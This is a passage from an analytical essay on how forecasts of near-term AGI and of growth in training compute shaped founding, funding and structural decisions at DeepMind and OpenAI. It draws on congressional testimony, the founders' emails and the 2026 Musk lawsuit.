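Carey stressed that these are upper limits. No company would readily spend its entire research budget on a single experiment, so the trend was likely to end well before it reached them. His conclusion also holds if the inputs are quite wrong. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million instead of $10 million, the trend could continue for only about seven months longer. The doubling time has a larger effect. If compute doubled every 4.5 months, as Sevilla and colleagues found after removing the largest systems, a $200 billion experiment would be six to eight years away instead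 of about five.

Carey called Brockman's five-year expectation "a bold prediction". He estimated that private organisations would fall behind the trend before the five years were up, and that even the US government could keep pace for only about another year. The same inputs imply that if computing became 18 times cheaper in those five years (the fast case), Brockman's 125,000-fold increase would still require spending on the largest experiment to rise 7,000-fold, to about $70 billion. In the slow case, spending would have to reach nearly $500 billion. Proven hardware could perhaps have performed the operations, but Brockman didn't tell the committee who would pay for them.

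In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded that the growth could not last long, citing the limited supply of AI chips as well as the expense.

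## The argument that near-term AGI could not be ruled out

OpenAI's study of training compute didn't mention AGI. But within weeks Brockman was citing it as a reason to think AGI might come sooner than most people expected. Sutskever did the same in a keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference on 9 November 2018, saying that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility".

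### Sutskever's argument

Synced's *OpenAI Founder* reported the talk. Laid out in steps, with the links between them made explicit, the argument is:

1. For six years deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had repeatedly broken through barriers that people thought insurmountable.
2. Much of this progress came from computing power, because neural networks can make use of all the computing available.
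3. The computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over the same years.
4. Nobody could say when the progress would stop.
5. AGI in the near term was therefore a serious possibility.

Sutskever supported the claim about barriers with results from several areas. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, the error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. In English-to-French translation, the BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018. Neural networks could also generate impressive pictures, and programs could beat professional players at Go and the team video game Dota 2.

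The ImageNet result is the strongest of these. Brockman told Congress that people score about 95% on the test, so machines went from making five times as many mistakes as people to making fewer. The translation result looks more like steady improvement, at two points a year, than a breakthrough. The Dota 2 result depends on the version of the game. Brockman wrote in his testimony that OpenAI Five, which played the full five-a-side game, was at semi-professional level in June 2018, but he also listed that game among those in which machines could rival the best players.

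All these tasks come with plenty of examples or practice games. Synced noted that researchers were still working on reasoning, abstraction and robustness, among other problems. Past success is a good reason to expect more progress if the remaining problems are similar, but Sutskever's examples don't show that they are. He did not guarantee that AGI would follow.

### Brockman's version

Brockman had already tried to explain why success at separate tasks might lead towards AGI. In his written testimony he said that researchers trying to solve harder problems had built more general learning systems, because they let the machine learn more for itself instead of supplying the knowledge by hand. He said that a system that could learn to recognise images at record levels could also learn to recognise speech. The same learning method does work for both tasks, but a network trained on photographs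 still can't transcribe a conversation, and AGI requires one system that can do both and much else.

He also thought neural networks could grow much larger. The networks of 2018 usually had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has real ones, though he warned that the two numbers were not directly comparable.

According to the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Bill Foster, one of the congressmen at the hearing, had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s and had recently worked through part of a tutorial on modern ones. He found the algorithms not so different, but called the difference in computing power "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even if nobody had any brilliant new ideas.

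Another witness, Tim Persons, was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and technology for Congress. He said general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Brockman replied that too many arguments about AGI relied on emotion or intuition, and that OpenAI preferred to look at measured trends. But he added that the growth in computing "doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon", only that "we're in a fog" for the next five years, while the growth lasted.

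Persons answered that human intelligence is hard to imitate when nobody can properly define it, and that working with large and complex data sets is "much easier to say than to do". Neither point was about the growth in computing. But he and Brockman may have disagreed less than the committee assumed. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years can call it unlikely without ruling it out. Without numerical probabilities, the committee could not tell how much they disagreed.

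Brockman continued to make this case in a September talk, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*. In the abstract, Brockman (2018) credits OpenAI's recent results to "simple ideas coupled with large amounts of computation" and links the growth in computing to planning for AGI. He titled another talk that year "Can we rule out near-term AGI?"

### What OpenAI's leaders had said before

Brockman had sounded more cautious in November 2016, when he testified at the Senate's first hearing on AI. In his written evidence, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he gave no date for AGI and reminded senators that advanced AI had seemed "just around the corner for decades". The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported that at the hearing he put general AI "ten to a hundred years away" and thought it more important to work on questions that people could already answer.

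That range, from 2026 to 2116, is almost too wide to be useful, but its lower bound is early. In June 2018 he asked whether the growth in computing over roughly the next five years might be enough, which would allow for AGI as early as about 2023. Between the two hearings, OpenAI had measured the growth in training compute, which may be why he changed his emphasis. He gave nearly the same advice at both hearings, asking the government to measure progress in AI.

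It is hard to find public statements from these years in which OpenAI's leaders name a year or a probability for human-level AI. In its 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI gave a reason for not naming one, which was that the field's "surprising history" made it hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach.

In his essay *The Merge*, Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when people would merge with machines or be overtaken by them fell between 2025 and 2075. He didn't choose a year himself, but thought it would probably happen "sooner than most people think". He wrote that the most surprising thing he had learned at OpenAI was how closely AI breakthroughs followed increases in computing power.

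Altman also argued that hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But multiplying two exponentials gives only a faster exponential. If computing doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, their product grows 2.8-fold every year for as long as both trends last. In a double exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking. AI that helps design better chips, which Altman mentioned, could have this effect, but he did not estimate how strong it was.

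On 6 June 2017, while he was still co-chair of OpenAI, Musk responded on Twitter to a survey of AI researchers. According to Fortune (2022), which reproduces his tweet, the survey's date for machines that could do any task at least as well as people was 2060. Musk thought 2030 to 2040 was more likely, because 2060 "would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential". He added in another tweet that he hoped he was wrong. The headline of International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?* gave people 30 years, although Musk's dates were 13 to 23 years away.

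Musk's range starts two years after Legg's mean of 2028, but it is for a harder target, AI that outperforms people at everything. Musk gave no probability for that range. His reason is also incomplete, because exponential growth could still take until 2060 to reach a distant enough target.

Sutskever had been more specific in a private email to Musk in July 2017, where his best case implied AGI between 2023 and 2025. If he still held that view in November 2018, "near term" could have meant as little as five years, but the audience could not have known this.

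### What could prove the claim wrong

Legg attached probabilities to years, so we can work out how much each further year without AGI should surprise him. Sutskever put no probability on his "serious possibility" and no limit on the "near term", so we cannot name a date by which he would clearly have been wrong.

Even with numbers, the claim would be hard to refute by waiting. Suppose one person gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, another gives it 1%, and we start out thinking each is equally likely to have the right figure. If ten years pass without AGI, the first person had expected that with a probability of 90% and the second with 99%:

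0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 48%

So our confidence in the 10% figure falls only from 50% to 48%. If AGI does arrive, our confidence rises to 91%:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%

The bolder forecaster would therefore gain far more credit from a correct prediction than they would lose from a failed one. If someone keeps giving a 10% chance to things that never happen, only a long record can show that their estimates are too high. If 50 events are independent and each really has a 10% chance, the chance that none of them happens is about 0.5%.

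The reasons behind the claim are easier to test than the claim itself. The claim would be much weaker if training compute stopped growing, or if much larger networks performed no better than smaller ones. Brockman expected the growth in compute to last five more years, which can be checked at the end of that period.

Saying only that near-term AGI can't be ruled out is also a weak argument, because the same could have been said in 1976. McCarthy suspected then that computers were already fast enough, and nobody could prove that the missing ideas were decades away. Sutskever and Brockman therefore had to show that something had changed, and most of their case rests on the results since 2012 and the computing used to produce them.

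The following year, Brockman and Sutskever put the case more mildly in *The OpenAI Mission*. They wrote that the rapid progress of deep learning justified giving AGI serious thought, but that it was hard to judge how far away AGI was. Sutskever, then in his early thirties, added that he had come to think it might arrive on "a timescale relevant to my lifetime", which could mean half a century.

### Why a small chance can justify precautions

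Synced quoted the philosopher Vincent C. Müller, who argued that if the stakes are high enough, even a small possibility, "say, 3%", justifies research on the risks.

The reasoning is a simple multiplication. A precaution is worth its cost if

chance of the danger × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

Suppose a $10 million research programme would prevent a tenth of the harm from a danger that has a 3% chance of occurring. The programme is worthwhile if the harm would exceed $3.3 billion, which is small for a technology that might transform the whole economy. If the chance is 0.003%, the harm would have to exceed $3.3 trillion. "We can't rule it out" is compatible with both probabilities, so a government can't decide how much to spend from that phrase alone.

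Brockman asked for precautions modest enough that the vagueness of his probability did not matter much. He recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution" and wanted governments to measure how fast AI was progressing and what might hold it back. He told the committee that this needed no new agency, since existing ones could run competitions and set up standard tests. Better measurement would also help make his estimate more precise.

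Müller's argument doesn't require AGI to be near, since a 3% chance of disaster in 50 years could also justify some research today. An early date adds urgency because some precautions take a long time. Altman made this point in *The Merge*, where he wrote that worldwide coordination "doesn't happen quickly". Brockman thought the main danger of AGI was the speed of the change it could cause, which would leave little time to prepare once that change began.

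### Garfinkel's opposite reading of the same data

Ben Garfinkel accepted OpenAI's measurements but thought they could just as easily be a reason for pessimism. People had already seen how much AI improved after 2012. Garfinkel argued that if they then learned that computing had grown much faster than they thought, they should conclude that each increase in computing brings less progress than they had assumed. They should also expect the growth to end sooner than they had thought, since faster growth reaches its financial and physical limits earlier.

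Suppose the progress of those six years amounted to ten units and all came from computing. Someone who thought computing had grown at the pace of Moore's law, about 12-fold or 3.6 doublings, would attribute 2.8 units to each doubling. But a 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, so each one brought only 0.55 units. If laboratories then ran out of money and growth fell back to the pace of Moore's law, progress would continue at only a fifth of its previous rate.

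Garfinkel relied only on the weaker assumption, which OpenAI shared, that computing was one of the main drivers of progress. He concluded that, unless something major changed, we should expect progress to slow fairly soon and expect to be "underwhelmed" by how far AI had come by then.

This exposes a weakness in Sutskever's argument. The growth in computing had already helped to break the barriers, so the growth and the broken barriers are not separate reasons for optimism. Learning about the extra computing afterwards only shows that the same progress had required more computing than it seemed.

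Garfinkel considered pessimism the normal response to figures like these. Drug companies worry that their output has stayed steady while their research spending has grown exponentially and their tools have become far more powerful. Economists have found similar patterns in agriculture and chip manufacturing. He wrote that anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should give clear and compelling reasons.

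He described one way to do so, which requires three things:

- an estimate of the least computing needed to match what the human brain does, from evidence unrelated to how much progress computing currently buys
- a prediction that this much will be available before the growth hits its limits
- an argument that having it would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that can do a large share of what people do.

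If all three held, OpenAI's data would mean that computing would reach the required level sooner than expected, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make a convincing case for all three. Even if someone did, he didn't think the data alone should do much to raise anyone's probability of near-term AGI. It should mainly change how soon they expected AGI, if it was coming in the near term at all.

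Carey's milestones show why the conditions are hard to meet together. On Moravec's low estimate of the brain's computing power, AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times as much computing as a human childhood, and it could only play Go. If that estimate is right, computing alone is far from enough. The median estimate avoids this problem, but the largest training runs would reach it only around the time Carey expected private companies to run out of money.

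Sutskever could still reply that near-term AGI can be a serious possibility without a convincing case that it will happen. If the three conditions are independent and each has an even chance of holding, there is one chance in eight that all three hold. That is far too low to predict near-term AGI, but high enough to prepare for it. Garfinkel's objection works against using the growth in computing as evidence that AGI is near, but it doesn't show that the chance is negligible.

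### Whether deep learning was enough

Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had argued repeatedly that deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI on its own. Synced quoted his advice to treat deep learning "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". He thought the way to AGI was to understand the human mind. If he was right, training ever larger networks would not be enough, however long computing power kept growing.

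That still leaves open when AGI might arrive. AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, so researchers at the leading laboratories were already using more than networks alone. AGI could still come early if the other tools Marcus had in mind were easy to find, but it could take many decades if they depended on a detailed understanding of the mind. Sutskever also listed missing ideas in his 2017 email, so much of his disagreement with Marcus may have been about how hard such ideas would be to find.

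Brockman answered similar doubts in June 2018, though he did not mention Marcus. When VentureBeat asked him about researchers who thought human-level AI would require moving past deep learning, he said the question was not quite the right one and discussed the data, computing and algorithms that every AI system depends on.

Data was becoming less of an obstacle, he argued, because networks no longer needed people to label every example. One OpenAI network had learned from 7,000 ordinary books. Computing could also produce new data, as when OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota 2 against itself every day. Computing was growing at the rate OpenAI had just measured. The sceptics doubted the algorithms, and he admitted that he was unsure about them. OpenAI's systems used simple ideas that had not yet reached their limits, and nobody could tell whether they would eventually break down.

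This answer was candid, but it does not refute Marcus's objection, and Brockman's own figures give the objection some support. The best human players of Dota 2 had at least 12,000 hours of practice, so OpenAI Five played more than 100 times as much every day as one of them had in a whole career. This was possible only because a computer can run the game at any speed and as many times as its programmers like. Nobody can speed up and repeat starting a company or making a business deal in the same way, and Brockman had given Congress both as examples of what an AGI would do.

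## What the forecasts changed at DeepMind and OpenAI

Brockman and Sutskever used the possibility of near-term AGI to raise money. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that they could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". That June, he told Congress only that near-term AGI could not be ruled out.

We can judge how much such forecasts mattered by asking what the founders had to believe to make each of the main decisions at the two laboratories. Some decisions depended on an expected date for AGI, some on a belief that computing power would determine who built it, and some only on a fear that somebody else would build it first.

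### DeepMind's founding

When Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, Legg's most likely date for AGI was 15 years away, and the mean of his forecast was 18 years away.

Hassabis had wanted to build AI long before he met Legg. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than 30 hours, said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis was obsessed with AI in his teens. He turned down a cheque worth more than $1 million in today's money so that he could study computer science at Cambridge. His first company tried to put early AI into computer games. By Mallaby's account, it failed because he demanded too much from his engineers. Hassabis would probably have tried again to build AI without Legg's forecast, though a date within 20 years was a reason not to wait.

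The date mattered more in the search for investors, because DeepMind had nothing to sell. Hassabis looked for money at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for AI enthusiasts. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, he spent a year trying to get an invitation. He needed one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference and believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did. Accounts differ on how they met. *Book Review*, a blog post about Mallaby's biography, reports that Legg brought Hassabis to the conference and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby told his audience that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about bishops and knights in chess, and pitched the company at Thiel's house the next day.

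A forecast of AGI within 20 years won over Thiel, who paid $2 million for half of DeepMind, but 20 years was too long for ordinary venture capital investors. Mallaby called the sum derisory, but said that nobody else was crazy enough to invest when the first product was clearly more than a decade away. Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was and eventually stopped investing.

Mallaby's account of the pitch doesn't give a year for AGI, and neither does the passage of DeepMind's business plan quoted in *The Infinity Machine*, UX Magazine's extract from the biography. That passage is about method. Hassabis called it a mistake to think "that language is intelligence expressed", because he believed a machine had to act in the world, or in a simulation such as a game, before it could understand anything. Legg's 2009 sketch of an AGI also had a system that learns from reward at its base,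 with a deep network on top. According to Mallaby, DeepMind's "secret sauce" from 2012 was successfully combining reward learning with deep networks. Legg's list of components is easier to see in DeepMind's early work than his date.

### What Legg told job applicants

Legg also used his forecast in hiring. He told TIME that he often talked to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

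If people who found early AGI absurd were less likely to join DeepMind, then agreement about timelines among its staff is probably poor evidence that the timelines were right. Legg had conceded a similar bias among the experts he consulted in 2009. By 2023 he had started an internal AGI community with about 600 members, a quarter of the company.

The date also served as a deadline for safety research. Legg led the technical safety team, and in 2023 he estimated a 70% chance that he and others would have made such systems safe by 2028. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the same year. If the two events were independent, the chance of having AGI by then without a solution would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. They probably aren't, because unexpectedly fast progress towards AGI would leave less time for safety research, which would make the figure higher.

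### The sale to Google

DeepMind soon needed more money than its first investors would provide, and Mallaby describes three possible buyers. Google was keen, partly because the father of its co-founder Larry Page had worked on early AI. Hassabis then had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, mainly to make Google move faster. Zuckerberg promised to make AI central to Facebook, but he was just as excited about augmented reality and 3-D printing when Hassabis brought them up, and Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg wasn't serious about AI. Musk also tried to buy the company, but Hassabis pointed out that he didn't have much computing power.

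Google bought DeepMind at the beginning of 2014 for £400 million, or $658 million.

Access to computing was therefore a reason to refuse Musk, though perhaps not the only one, since he was rich enough to buy computers. It is harder to say how much it drew Hassabis to Google. Mallaby puts more weight on money. He doubts that DeepMind could have stayed independent, because its research needed so much capital, and says that Google later put nearly a billion dollars a year into the company.

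Google's computing proved valuable to DeepMind. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics cards from Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, for its Go program AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600 in total. But Sutskever had heard that Google Brain used up DeepMind's quota when it trained its own networks. His claims about DeepMind were a competitor's estimates, and he was using them to ask for more hardware.

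DeepMind would have needed a rich owner in 2014 even if its founders had expected AGI in 2060, so the sale to Google did not depend on a belief that AGI was near.

### OpenAI's first billion

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

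The email, in *OpenAI Email Archives*, mentions neither a date nor computing power. In June Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. He wanted a board of five to oversee them: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology founders Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Such a modest request suggests that he did not think hardware would decide the race.

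Altman's argument depended on AGI being reasonably close, because nobody would hurry to beat Google to something 200 years away, but almost any date within his lifetime would have been soon enough. It also depended on Google looking like the probable winner, which its purchase of DeepMind had made much more plausible. Mallaby thinks Musk's own failure to buy DeepMind helped make him receptive to the argument.

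Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide, but he gave no estimate of what AGI would cost. The non-profit raised much less than $1 billion. It received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

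At the start, OpenAI's most urgent expense was staff. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk told Brockman to offer new recruits more, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Three days earlier, Musk had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two to three years.

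### From people to computers

In February 2016 Sutskever still thought computing mattered less than people. He told Musk that top people produce the powerful ideas, and that massive computer clusters were "very worth getting" but "play a less important role".

OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft that September fit this view. Microsoft offered $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote its cloud service. Altman said his team wanted more certainty about capacity. Musk answered that the terms made him nauseous and that OpenAI should take spare computing time without a contract. Microsoft then dropped the requirement to promote its service and offered a $50 million agreement that either side could end at any time. Musk agreed, but he had been willing to risk OpenAI's supply of computing to protect its public image.

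By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, because researchers had learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips. "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly," he wrote. Previously, a large cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but it couldn't make a single large experiment finish any sooner, so a university could still compete with Google. Now researchers could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times as a result.

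OpenAI's own work also showed that it needed more computing power. Each experiment on the one-against-one version of Dota 2 used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the five-against-five version to need experiments at least ten times as large. He asked for ten times as many graphics cards within one or two months. Musk replied the next day that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

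OpenAI's leaders had already made computing their priority because of what they saw in their own experiments and at Google. OpenAI published its graph of training compute almost a year after this exchange, so the graph can't have persuaded them to do so.

### Less than $10 billion

Sutskever's best case for AGI, which implied a date between 2023 and 2025, comes from an email he sent to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017. The email, titled "The business of building AGI", is mostly about hardware. "If our computers are too slow, no amount of cleverness will result in AGI," he wrote. He expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for another four or five years.

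He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics cards to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the upper limit at $12 million for the equipment and $5–6 million to run it over the next year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, but he thought "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

He doesn't explain in the email how he reached $10 billion, but the figure depends heavily on his hardware forecast. It is about 830 times the cost of the expansion he was asking for, so it would buy about 830 times as much computing if hardware stopped improving. If chips became ten times faster every year for four years at the same price, it would buy about 8 million times as much.

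The forecast also explains why a charity might not be able to raise enough money. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees, who cost about $16.5 million a year if they all received the standard offer of early 2016, a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. The proposed expansion would have cost about the same again. A non-profit with wealthy donors could cover that, and would need another source of money only if spending kept growing exponentially, as Sutskever expected.

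OpenAI's later accounts make the conclusion sound stronger than it does in the emails. In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that in early 2017 it began calculating how much computing an AGI might plausibly require, and that everyone understood it would need "billions of dollars per year". The emails from that year mention smaller sums:

| Date | Who | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion of hardware in total |
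| August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, in notes by Shivon Zilis | About $100 million for a data centre |
| August 2017 | Zilis, on what would satisfy them | $200 million to $1 billion in the first round |
| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, reported by Altman through Zilis | Hundreds of millions from donations |
| December 2018 | Musk | "Billions per year immediately or forget it" |

(Zilis was acting as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI.)

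Some of these sums cover only a first step, and the founders may have discussed larger ones in person. But OpenAI wrote its account while defending itself against a claim that it had betrayed its charitable purpose, and a need for billions of dollars a year made the change of structure look unavoidable. The emails support a weaker conclusion, that by mid-2017 OpenAI's leaders thought AGI would take far more computing than they could pay for.

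### Cerebras and the for-profit plan

Sutskever's July email also urged OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He had in mind Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips. He thought its design was far ahead of the alternatives, and that exclusive access would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors if the chips turned out to be real.

On 13 July Brockman and Musk discussed merging with Cerebras, and then OpenAI's own structure. Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 20 July Sutskever listed designing a for-profit structure and negotiating merger terms with Cerebras among OpenAI's next tasks. On 21 July Brockman set out a path in which OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company for "AI research + hardware", and at some unknown date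 a government project.

All this happened within nine days of Sutskever's $10 billion estimate, so the belief in computing probably helped cause the turn to a for-profit. The two were also linked in practice, because a non-profit has no shares to offer the owners of a chip company.

There was also fear of rivals. Sutskever justified the hardware by comparing OpenAI with Google, and on 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, calling it "maybe another reason to change course". On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2. That night Musk called the victory "the triggering event" and told the others it was time for OpenAI's next step.

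OpenAI never completed the merger with Cerebras. By March 2018, OpenAI expected to test a chip in August, and Cerebras planned to give others remote access in September, which would have given OpenAI a head start of about a month.

### Who would control it

The for-profit plan failed because of a disagreement over control. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

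They wrote that they had raised this so late because success had seemed too hubristic to expect, so they had not seriously considered its implications. This bears on how seriously they took their own forecasts, because only ten weeks earlier Sutskever had described a best case in which AGI might be six years away. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. The founders' personal financial gain was therefore another motive for the for-profit plan, besides forecast dates, computing and rivals.

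An early date for AGI mattered to the dispute. Zilis noted in August that Brockman and Sutskever would accept Musk's control for an initial two to three years if power was guaranteed to be distributed afterwards. If AGI were 50 years away, it would hardly matter who ran the company until 2020. But in Sutskever's best case, OpenAI might be making real progress by the end of that period, and he and Brockman doubted that Musk would then give up control.

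Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI remained a non-profit.

### Musk's departure

OpenAI still needed computing after the talks collapsed. In January 2018 it was considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described it as a way for people to buy computing in advance. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers objected, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy the organisation's credibility.

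On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk responded to the count within an hour, writing to OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He mentioned neither a date for AGI nor its computing requirements.

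Later that day, Karpathy wrote that he strongly suspected computing would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" for AGI, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He put DeepMind's operating costs for 2016 at about $250 million, excluding computing, and concluded that OpenAI could never compete on that scale by itself. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding it with the profits from self-driving cars. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever, calling it "exactly right". They didn't want to join Tesla, and Musk left OpenAI in February.

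In the email that contains the claim about AGI within ten years, Brockman countered with a proposal for a major expansion of OpenAI within three years, with custom hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team. He added that the people he and Sutskever had convinced had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

This is direct evidence, from the time, that OpenAI's leaders used a date to raise money. Ten years from January 2018 is also the start of 2028, the year Legg forecast. But Brockman claimed only that AGI "can" happen by then, and he had reason to make the fundraising sound promising, because he was trying to keep a major donor who had just told him that OpenAI was failing.

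### The Charter

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and it promised to use any influence it had over AGI for the benefit of all. It also made an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

The draft suggested a typical trigger for this, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". The commitment therefore depends only on a short-range numerical forecast. People who expected AGI in 2028 or in 2060 could all sign it without having to act on it for years. The trigger is also vague about who decides. If OpenAI gave the other project a 40% chance and the project gave itself 60%, the draft would leave them to work it out case by case.

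The founders' own results seem to have changed how near they thought AGI was. In late April Zilis passed on news from Altman that the Dota 2 program was improving sharply, which was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with events in the summer of 2017, when a Dota 2 victory had also prompted Musk to act.

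### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investment while remaining under the non-profit's control. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would belong to the non-profit. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake in the company. The first investors included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures.

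The first reason given in the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk is the "exponential growth of compute investments in the field", which had forced OpenAI to expand much faster than planned. OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit. Computing and competition are hard to separate as reasons, because OpenAI's needs depended partly on how much others were spending.

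The announcement doesn't give a date for AGI, but investors had to think about one. Suppose an investor expects either 100 times their money or nothing, and wants a return of 20% a year, the rate Brockman had used in 2016 to value shares for recruits. Over ten years at that rate, $1 has to become $6.19. Over 20 years it has to become $38.34. The chance of success that makes the bet worthwhile is therefore:

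6.19 ÷ 100 = 6% if the payoff comes in ten years

38.34 ÷ 100 = 38% if it comes in 20 years

A 10% chance of AGI within a decade would justify the investment, but the same chance within two decades would not. Investors might also make money from something short of AGI, so the chance of AGI needed to justify investing is lower in both cases. Even so, Brockman's "≤10 years" forecast helped him a great deal with investors and much less with donors, who did not expect a return.

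### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the nine jurors unanimously found on 18 May that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

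The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury took less than two hours to decide that both periods had run out. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether the cost of computing had justified the change. Musk said he would appeal. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still open in May, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

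The trial made more of the record public, including Brockman's personal work journals. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* describes hundreds of pieces of evidence and testimony from several witnesses who questioned Altman's truthfulness. This testimony is another reason to rely on emails from the time rather than on what OpenAI's leaders later said about them.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had agreed by 2018 that OpenAI would probably need major investors, and the emails support this. Large language models were not the plan in 2017, although SFist says the money was for them. At that time Sutskever expected to find the missing algorithm by having programs compete with one another in simulations, and Brockman still called this their "credible path" in January 2018. They had decided they needed enormous amounts of computing before they settled on the kind of system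 that would use it.

Outside the courthouse, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, spoke of Musk's "long history of very bad predictions" about the company. In December 2018 Musk had put its chance of being relevant to Google at "0%. Not 1%," but only if its execution and resources did not change dramatically. OpenAI later raised billions of dollars, and by the time of the verdict it was worth $852 billion.

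The emails are an incomplete record, even apart from the redactions. A reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* commented that powerful people keep sensitive conversations to the telephone. Another replied that the founders clearly had long discussions about AGI, and that both Musk and Altman had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015. The people writing the emails may have had a date in mind without mentioning it.

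### A date, computing power or a rival

With that caution, we can estimate what each decision required:

| Decision | A date for AGI | A belief that computing was decisive | Fear of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding DeepMind, 2010 | Within a few decades | No | No |
| Selling DeepMind, 2014 | No | Helpful, but money mattered more | No |
| Founding OpenAI, 2015 | Within a few decades | No | Yes |
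| Announcing $1 billion, 2015 | No | No | Yes |
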